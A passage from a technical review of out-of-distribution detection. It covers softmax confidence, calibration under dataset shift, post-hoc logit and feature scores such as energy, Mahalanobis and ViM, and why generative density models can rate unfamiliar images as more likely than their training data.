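| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.872 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 |

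Confidence fell on every ordinary image collection, but not in order of unfamiliarity. The network was more confident about noise than about photographs of classrooms. For the last row, an optimizer changed each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3 to raise the network's confidence. The detector then ranked the altered noise as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images in almost every comparison.

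### Drift towards the best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that the fall in confidence belongs to a wider pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to approach one constant value. That value is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single answer for a model that never sees its input:

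$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct output for training example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the solution is the frequency of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes each get 10%. For a model that predicts a number and its uncertainty, the solution is the average training value with a wide spread around it.

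To test this, Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the test data was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. They recorded the average probability that the classifier gave to test inputs coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means that the classifier separates them perfectly. They measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With ten equally common classes, the divergence is about 2.3 for a completely certain prediction and zero for an even split.

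The experiments covered eight datasets, including distorted photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new customers. They used convolutional networks and a transformer, with three training losses. In nearly all of them, outputs moved closer to the constant as the unfamiliarity score rose. In models that also predicted their own uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew with the shift. The constant solution requires this growth, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the network's outputs just become small.

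The evidence has some weaknesses. Almost all of the tests involve covariate shift, so they are less informative about new kinds of object. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the model got wrong, to strengthen the shift. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence even on familiar data, so this choice alone would move the average towards the constant. They also point out that a test set made up of one common type of training image would score as highly unfamiliar on the unfamiliarity score, although the network would handle it well.

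In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer multiplies its input $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$, the bias. During training, the weights come to respond mainly to the few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller than usual. Each later layer shrinks the signal further, and by the last layers the biases contribute most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

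Suppose three quarters of the training pictures are dogs and one quarter are cats, and the biases put the "dog" logit $\log 3$, or about 1.1, above the "cat" logit. A clear picture of a dog adds 6 to this difference, for a confidence of 0.999. If an unfamiliar picture produces the same features at a tenth of the strength, the difference is 1.7 and the confidence is 0.85. If it produces none of these features, the confidence is 0.75, the share of dogs in the training data.

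In this example, the constant answer is still "dog", with moderately high confidence. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set were healthy, the network could label an input that activated no features "healthy" with 95% confidence. Nobody would receive a warning, even though the network had reverted to the constant answer as described. This reversion lowers confidence most usefully when there are many training classes of about equal frequency.

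A classifier whose confidence drops will still answer unless someone has given it a way to abstain. Kang and colleagues compared two systems on a task that gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One was a standard classifier that always chose the most probable class, and the other predicted how many points each action would bring. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for any single label is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points, against 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, the second system's predictions moved towards these values and it abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never abstained.

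That comparison favors the second system, because the standard classifier had no confidence threshold. Under these rules, answering is better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 80%, and an 80% threshold would have made the classifier abstain at least sometimes. The experiment still shows that the outcome depends heavily on what the constant answer is.

Kang and colleagues also report cases in which outputs moved away from the constant. When they made small changes to handwritten digits to mislead the network, the altered digits produced larger features and more extreme outputs than the originals, probably because the changes had aligned them with the network's weights. Another case involved a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its outputs moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but when the researchers added speckled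 noise, its features grew and it predicted higher ages. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

### Two meanings of "far"

The theorem and the experiments are compatible because they use different notions of distance. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out that Hein and colleagues move an input "far" away by scaling up its values, whereas detection benchmarks use unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values. Scaling up an input makes the features larger, but an unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness usually makes them smaller because it lacks the patterns they respond to.

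Pearce and colleagues combine both effects in one approximate formula. Let $r$ be the length of the feature vector, and let $q$ be the cosine of the angle between that vector and the weights of the nearest class, so that $q = 1$ is a perfect match. If the weights of the $K$ classes have length 1 and spread out evenly, as they do under neural collapse, then

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-r\left(q+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

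With ten classes, a familiar input with feature strength $r=10$ and match $q=0.9$ has a confidence of 0.9996. An unfamiliar input with weaker features ($r=5$) and a poorer match ($q=0.5$) has a confidence of 0.70. Magnifying the unfamiliar input until $r=20$ raises its confidence to 0.99996, higher than the familiar input's, although the match is no better.

This is why drawings of classifiers with two input dimensions can be misleading. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to move it far from the origin, which magnifies the input, and there are few patterns for the network to learn. Pearce and colleagues ran a less selective test with black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. They sampled more than 100 million random patterns and looked at those that received the highest confidence for each digit. All of these contained features resembling that digit.

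The arrangement of the final-layer weights also affects how well a network separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three types of digit, either fixing these weights in various positions or letting the network learn them. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or learned weights were good at separating digits from pictures of clothing.

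Pearce and colleagues estimated why softmax confidence sometimes fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image collections, using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. A confidence-based score had an average AUROC of 0.884. A second score, which estimated how common each feature vector was among the training images, reached 0.926. They attribute the difference of 4.2 percentage points to the softmax step, which can give unfamiliar features high confidence and can't separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar but ambiguous ones. They attribute the 7.4 points between the second score and a perfect AUROC to overlap, meaning unfamiliar inputs with the same features as familiar ones.

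The split between the two losses varied widely. In the network trained on clothing, 9.7 points were lost to the softmax step and only 1.5 to overlap, compared with 2.0 and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. The overlap estimate is probably somewhat high, because it includes any error in the second score. Both losses almost disappeared with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, but its test collections, such as satellite images, pets and flowers, were very different from one another.

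Neither the theorem nor the drift towards a constant covers unfamiliar inputs whose features overlap with those of familiar ones. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, pictures of dogs had nearly the same features as pictures of cats. The features of the dog pictures were neither magnified nor weakened, so there was no reason for the network's confidence to change. Whether softmax confidence can be used to detect an unfamiliar input depends on whether the input's features are magnified, weakened or nearly the same as those of a familiar input.

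### Why calibration does not carry over

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

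If 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10$, or 0.07. A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful, since one that ignored its input and always returned the class frequencies would be perfectly calibrated on familiar data.

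Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence after training. It divides every logit by one number $T$, chosen to make the probabilities fit a set of held-out examples, and doesn't change the predicted class. Since the held-out examples come from the training distribution, $T$ corrects the overconfidence found there. Suppose that confidence and accuracy on such examples are both 90% after scaling. If blurred pictures then lower accuracy to 60% but confidence only to 80%, the classifier is overconfident by 20 points, an error that the held-out examples could not have revealed.

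Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low on mildly distorted images and rose considerably on heavily distorted ones, though it was still lower than with no correction. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, performed best under strong distortion, and five networks provided most of the benefit.

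For a model to stay calibrated, its confidence has to fall by as much as its accuracy does. In these tests confidence usually fell by less, so a drift towards the constant answer is not enough for calibration.

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes a deployed system encounters. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including different hospital scanners, tissue stains and wildlife camera locations. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Ensembles again improved calibration. Newer methods designed for shifted data didn't necessarily improve much on simpler ones.

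For single models, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration examples was the most effective step. It helped with every correction method Roschewitz and colleagues combined it with. But changes that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. This is probably because a correction strong enough for shifted images leaves the model underconfident on familiar ones unless it can tell the two apart, which requires out-of-distribution detection.

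A classifier cannot be calibrated in this sense on inputs from new classes. The cat-dog classifier is wrong about every airplane, so its confidence would have to be zero, but the larger of its two probabilities is always at least 0.5. Ovadia and colleagues therefore measured only how confident the classifiers were on such inputs. They gave digit classifiers pictures of letters, and most of the methods they compared, including those designed to estimate uncertainty, predicted digits with high confidence.

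## Detection scores computed from a trained classifier

Most OOD detectors leave the trained classifier unchanged and reduce its logits or features for an input to a single number, the detection score. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that these "post-hoc" detectors are the usual choice in practice. The best networks come pre-trained on large and sometimes private datasets, so few users can retrain them.

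### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is softmax confidence, which many papers call maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A familiar image usually has one clear answer, so low confidence suggests an unfamiliar one. Unlike softmax confidence, the maximum logit and the energy score also depend on the overall level of the logits:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

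For all three scores, a high value means "familiar". The two logit vectors from the previous section show the difference.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | 10 | 10.013 |
| (2, −3, −3) | 0.987 | 2 | 2.013 |

If $m$ is the class with the largest logit and $p_m$ is its softmax probability, the energy score equals $z_m - \log p_m$, which is the maximum logit plus a correction that is close to zero when the classifier is confident. For an image that shows two known objects, with logits of (10, 10, 5), confidence is only 0.50, but the energy score is 10.70, slightly above the maximum logit. In principle, a detector that uses either the energy score or the maximum logit does not have to reject an image just because it is ambiguous.

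Training doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, which these scores use, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. Dietterich and Guyer found that small initial weights and weight decay fixed it indirectly in their networks, by making each feature's weights sum to almost zero across the classes. The logits then have nearly the same sum for every input, so one such network could not produce both vectors in the table.

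The maximum logit is still useful in such a network because it measures the top class's average lead over all the classes, while softmax confidence depends mostly on the classes with the next-highest logits. Suppose a familiar but ambiguous image has logits of (6, 5, −5, −6), and an unfamiliar image with weak features has logits of (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The softmax confidences are almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.71, but the maximum logits are 6 and 1.5.

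ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes two changes to softmax confidence. It divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log p_m(x;T)\bigr), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

When $T$ is large, the largest probability is approximately $\frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_m - \bar{z}}{KT}$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. ODIN with a large temperature therefore ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average, much as the maximum logit does in a network with centered weights. The pixel shift is based on the assumption that confidence is easier to raise on images of known classes than on images of new ones. Dietterich and Guyer did not see this in their experiments, and they note that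 the ODIN paper offers no direct evidence for it. The shift also requires an extra backward pass through the network for every input.

Some unfamiliar inputs produce a few abnormally large feature values, which raise the logits. ReAct limits each feature to a ceiling $c$ before computing the logits and the energy score:

$$\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c), \qquad S_{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot \bar{h} + b_k}$$

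ReAct's benefit depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ReAct lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 57.5% to 30.8% on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When Müller and Hein tested it on another ResNet-50 with different OOD datasets, FPR95 rose from 95.9% to 99.4%. Two larger ResNets did equally badly with ReAct. Across all 44 networks in their study, ReAct lowered the average only from 53.0% to 51.0%.

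OpenMax, the early open-set method, also adjusts the logits. It measures how far an input's logit vector lies from the average vector of each likely class, and compares that distance with the largest distances in the training data. If the distance is extreme, OpenMax moves part of the class's logit to an added "unknown" class. For example, reducing the first logit of (10, 5, 5) to 4 would give the "unknown" class a logit of 6, and softmax would assign that class a probability of 0.53. The method still depends on unknown objects producing unusual logit vectors.

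### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of the training features. From the training data, the detector computes an average feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes, which records how features vary around those averages. The score is

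$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 within each class. A difference of 2 in the first feature adds 1 to the distance, while a difference of 0.5 in the second adds 25. The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

Nearest-neighbor distance avoids the Gaussian assumption. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, written $\hat{h} = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and finds the $k$-th closest training example $\hat{h}_{(k)}$:

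$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert$$

The detector has to store and search the training features, and it gives equal weight to every direction in feature space, whether or not it helps identify unfamiliar inputs.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures the length $r(x)$ of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them. Multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, this length becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class. Ranking inputs by the probability of that class is equivalent to ranking them by

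$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha\, r(x)$$

ViM can flag an input with large logits if its features point in an unusual direction. ViM's extra term doesn't help with a dog whose features match a cat's, because almost none of that feature vector lies outside the usual directions.

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that the maximum logit should outperform the Mahalanobis score, because the maximum logit uses only the features that matter for one class, while the Mahalanobis score applies the same weighting to every class. Dietterich and Guyer tested this prediction by withholding some classes of a dataset as novel. The table shows AUROC. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

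| Known and novel classes | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 known, 4 novel) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 known, 10 novel) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (6 known, 4 novel) | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The maximum logit beat the Mahalanobis score every time, and on ImageNette the Mahalanobis score did worse than chance. The maximum logit's advantage over softmax confidence was much smaller, at most about three percentage points.

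### Normalizing the features

Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others with similar accuracy. On NINCO, its FPR95 was 31.3% for one vision transformer and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, which classified ImageNet more accurately.

They attribute the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, nearly all vectors have about the same length, but SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied widely in length, both between and within classes. Inputs with short feature vectors received small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector accepted many OOD images. This also explains why the score often misses plain black or single-color images, which activate few features.

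Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the averages, the covariance matrix and the distances. With SwinV2-B, this lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The unscaled score had failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, and the rescaled one passed them all. Across 44 networks and five OOD collections, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Rescaling made results worse for three networks, two of which were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts.

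The table shows FPR95, so lower is better. Even without rescaling, the Mahalanobis score had a lower average FPR95 than the maximum logit (49.0%), the reverse of Dietterich and Guyer's result. The type of OOD data explains part of the disagreement. SSB-hard contains novel classes close to ImageNet's, while Textures contains close-up photographs of patterns. SSB-hard also comes from the researchers who defined the ImageNet splits that Dietterich and Guyer used.

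| Network and OOD collection | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, SSB-hard | 51.1% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| SwinV2-B, SSB-hard | 52.6% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| DeiT3-B, SSB-hard | 67.2% | 72.8% | 62.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, Textures | 40.7% | 30.4% | 26.5% |
| SwinV2-B, Textures | 47.7% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| DeiT3-B, Textures | 61.9% | 47.0% | 42.0% |

On all three networks, the maximum logit detected the novel classes better than the original Mahalanobis score did, but detected the textures less well. A plausible reason is that a close-up of a pattern produces an unusual combination of features overall, while a new object similar to a known one lacks only a few class-specific features. Rescaling removed much of the Mahalanobis score's disadvantage on the novel classes, but not all of it on SwinV2-B.

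### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

In *Position*, a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li and colleagues argue that better formulas can't solve the underlying problem. A feature score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a logit score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

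For feature scores, they divide the error of the Mahalanobis detector into parts. Let $A$ be its AUROC using all feature directions, $A_{\text{sel}}$ its AUROC using only the directions that work best for a given OOD collection, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the AUROC of the linear classifier trained on labeled ID and OOD features. Then

$$1 - A = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{sel}} - A)}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{sel}})}_{\text{other}}$$

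The first part is the error that remains even with labeled OOD examples. The second comes from counting directions that don't help separate the two groups, which accounted for the average loss of more than 10 percentage points described earlier. In the vision transformers, these irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. ViM and relative Mahalanobis, a variant that subtracts a distance computed without regard to class, are meant to reduce the influence of such directions using only ID data. On *ImageNet-OOD*, a collection of new classes designed to limit other differences from ImageNet, both methods improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score for these transformers and sometimes did worse.

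Li and colleagues also gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which ignores differences in spread. As they did, the Gaussian model fitted the ImageNet features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. This complicates Müller and Hein's explanation of Mahalanobis++, since a better Gaussian fit may not be the whole reason it improves detection.

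In practice, the energy score and the maximum logit don't avoid the problem of ambiguity, although the (10, 10, 5) example suggests they could. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so the correct label is ambiguous even though the image is in-distribution. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar overlap in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Low-confidence mistakes made up 93% of the errors on familiar images, and their energy scores fell in the same range as those of OOD images.

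A classifier can also make the opposite error and assign high confidence to an OOD input. On pictures of striped textures, every logit score did about as well as chance. Li and colleagues also measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. The average was 66.5% for softmax confidence and over 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

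They found the same problem in a language model called BART, trained to judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR95 was 95.0% to 95.7% depending on the score, compared with 95% for a random detector. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, they report an FPR95 of 83% to 88% in their table but above 92% in their text.

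Combining the two kinds of score helped only sometimes. Putting softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis score on the same scale and adding them improved detection of Textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM was also inconsistent, and no combination can make up for feature collapse.

Error fell slowly as models got larger. Even with the largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best practical score did worse. Choosing the feature directions using the OOD data closed much of this gap. In a separate comparison of 54 models, detection of ImageNet-OOD was much better when the pre-training data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Those models had probably already seen examples of the "new" classes.

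### What is argued and what is measured

Part of the thesis follows from the formulas alone. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

None of the scores includes an estimate of $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, the probability of the input under the OOD distribution. A detector that has only ID data can't estimate this without assuming something about what OOD inputs look like. The scores therefore measure something other than the odds that an input is OOD, but one defense of them is that a detector only has to rank inputs in nearly the same order as those odds would. How often the two orders agree has to be measured experimentally.

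Results vary with the model and the data. In Müller and Hein's tests, ConvNeXtV2-B with Mahalanobis++ accepted only 1.3% of the iNaturalist images, while their best network, EVA02-L, averaged 17.7% over five collections. Both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, so some of the OOD classes may have been familiar to them. The scores can work well on some tasks, but the objection remains that a user can't know in advance which task a deployed system will face.

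The experiments with ambiguous photographs and striped textures deliberately use difficult cases. They show that the errors occur, but the averages over whole collections are better evidence of how common the errors are. Rejecting an ambiguous photograph may also be right if the purpose is to avoid wrong answers. Similarly, SNLI is weak evidence because many of BART's confident answers could be correct. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so the change is a covariate shift.

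The error that Li and colleagues call irreducible is also specific to the last layer, and earlier layers may contain more information. Hassan and colleagues designed their method, Catalyst, to use some of it. Image networks usually average each feature over all positions in the picture before the final layer. Catalyst computes a statistic $f_i$ for each feature before this averaging, such as its maximum over the picture, and multiplies the energy score by the clipped total:

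$$S_{\text{Catalyst}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) \cdot \sum_i \min(f_i, c)$$

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Catalyst reduced average FPR95 from the energy score's 35.5% to 16.6%. Using averages instead of maxima gave 24.9%, so the information lost in averaging did help. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, averages did slightly better than maxima (28.4% against 29.9%, both down from 57.5%), so most of that improvement must come from measuring total feature activity, which the last layer already contains. Hassan and colleagues report only marginal gains over an existing method on the near-OOD test of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

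Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, combined confidence scores from several layers. This improved detection with CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. For one version, average FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, although it rose on one of the four OOD collections. The method hardly changed results for vision transformers trained as ordinary classifiers, the kind of model that Li and colleagues criticize most. Their early layers gave almost even probabilities to all the classes, so they added little to the final layer.

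Two 2026 papers that discuss the thesis largely accept it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites it as a reason not to judge uncertainty estimates by how well they detect OOD inputs. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, finds a similar gap between the information present and the information a detector can use. He measured how a network's output changed when he switched off some of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. A linear classifier given OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without those labels did worse. The gap varied widely. For one class of newsgroup posts, the AUROC was 0.88 with labels and 0.51 to 0.60 without them, but for a class of office memos it was 0.985 with labels and 0.937 without.

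Balachandran also shows that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In his first test on the memos, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The memos were supposed to be OOD, but they were still in the data used to train the network and fit the detector, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911.

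*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests detectors on 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. These images are in-distribution by the source-based definition, but their content is new. The paper paired eight networks with 21 post-hoc detectors, and every combination accepted at least 51% of the images as familiar at the usual threshold. An image-text model given the names of the new objects accepted only 6.0%. The information that model had been missing was which alternatives to consider, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' argument about irrelevant features. But it was trained on images paired with text, so its success doesn't show that a classifier trained only on the 1,000 classes retains the same information.

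## Why density models can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones

A classifier keeps mainly the information that separates its known classes, so its scores may not reflect much of what makes an image unfamiliar. A density model instead learns from unlabeled images to estimate $p(x)$, how probable a whole image is under the training distribution, and a detector can then flag images with low values. Christopher Bishop proposed checking a neural network's inputs this way in 1994.

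In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to their own training photographs. This is surprising because a density must integrate to 1, so raising it on the training images leaves less probability for everything else.

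### How a flow computes a density

Much of the research on this problem uses normalizing flows, because they compute $p(x)$ exactly. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list $z$ of equally many numbers. Training pushes the lists for real images towards a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

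$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The Gaussian term measures the simple distribution's density at $z$, and the volume term corrects for stretching by $f$. Suppose $x$ is a single number and $f(x) = 2x$. A narrow interval around $x$ becomes twice as wide, so it covers twice as much Gaussian probability, and the density at $x$ is twice the Gaussian density at $z$. In Glow, the flow that Nalisnick and colleagues studied most closely, many layers scale and shift half of the values by amounts that depend on the other half. The volume term of such a layer is the sum of the logarithms of its scales.

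Researchers often report densities in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more likely image.

### House numbers outscore the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothing. They then compared new images from each model's training collection with unfamiliar images.

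| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 bits | 2.389 bits (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 bits | 1.833 bits (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of log densities is higher for the house numbers, so the difference in averages is not due to a few outliers. The same reversal appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode an image in a smaller set of numbers and rebuild it. A model of celebrity faces also rated house numbers as more likely than faces. Averaging five separately trained flows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers scored higher throughout training.

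The reversal occurs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower densities. The model trained on CIFAR-10 also never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it gives house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term was causing the higher likelihoods. Images of house numbers had slightly lower values than familiar images on the Gaussian term, as expected, but their higher values on the volume term outweighed the difference. So the researchers built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, and the house numbers still scored higher.

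To explain this, they approximated the log density by a quadratic function around the average image, which is roughly the same for both collections. The house numbers' average advantage then depends on the spread of the pixel values:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma_z^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

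The three numbers measure how much less the house numbers vary than the CIFAR-10 photographs in each color channel. The factors $\alpha_c$ depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian. Since the $\alpha_c$ are squared, the sum can't be negative, whatever the weights. The explanation also predicts that washing out an image towards gray raises its density, and this happened for both collections. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and the formula covers only flows with a constant volume term, so the explanation doesn't fully account for the original result.

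### High density with little probability

A density is probability per unit of volume. A region can therefore have a high density and still hold almost no probability if it is small enough. The standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how extreme this can get. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - 500\log(2\pi)$$

which is highest at the origin. But the squared length of a sample averages 1,000, so nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the origin. The log density there is about 500 nats lower than at the origin (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Samples still fall there because the volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{999}$.

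Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers resemble the origin in this example. They point to the FashionMNIST flow, which gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one. They propose checking whether an input lies in the typical set, the region where samples actually fall:

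$$\bigl|-\log p(x) - H\bigr| \leq \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. A detector based on this rule flags inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low.

Their test averages $-\log p(x)$ over a group of images and compares the result with the training average. The table shows how many unfamiliar groups the test flagged in experiments with Glow. The test also flagged 1% to 2% of familiar groups.

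| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test helps detect a change in a whole stream of inputs but is much weaker for one or two images. It also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar densities, whatever the group size. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of densities as faces. When the training set was CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of groups of 150 CIFAR-100 images. The two collections have different classes, although the 2019 paper explains this result by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100.

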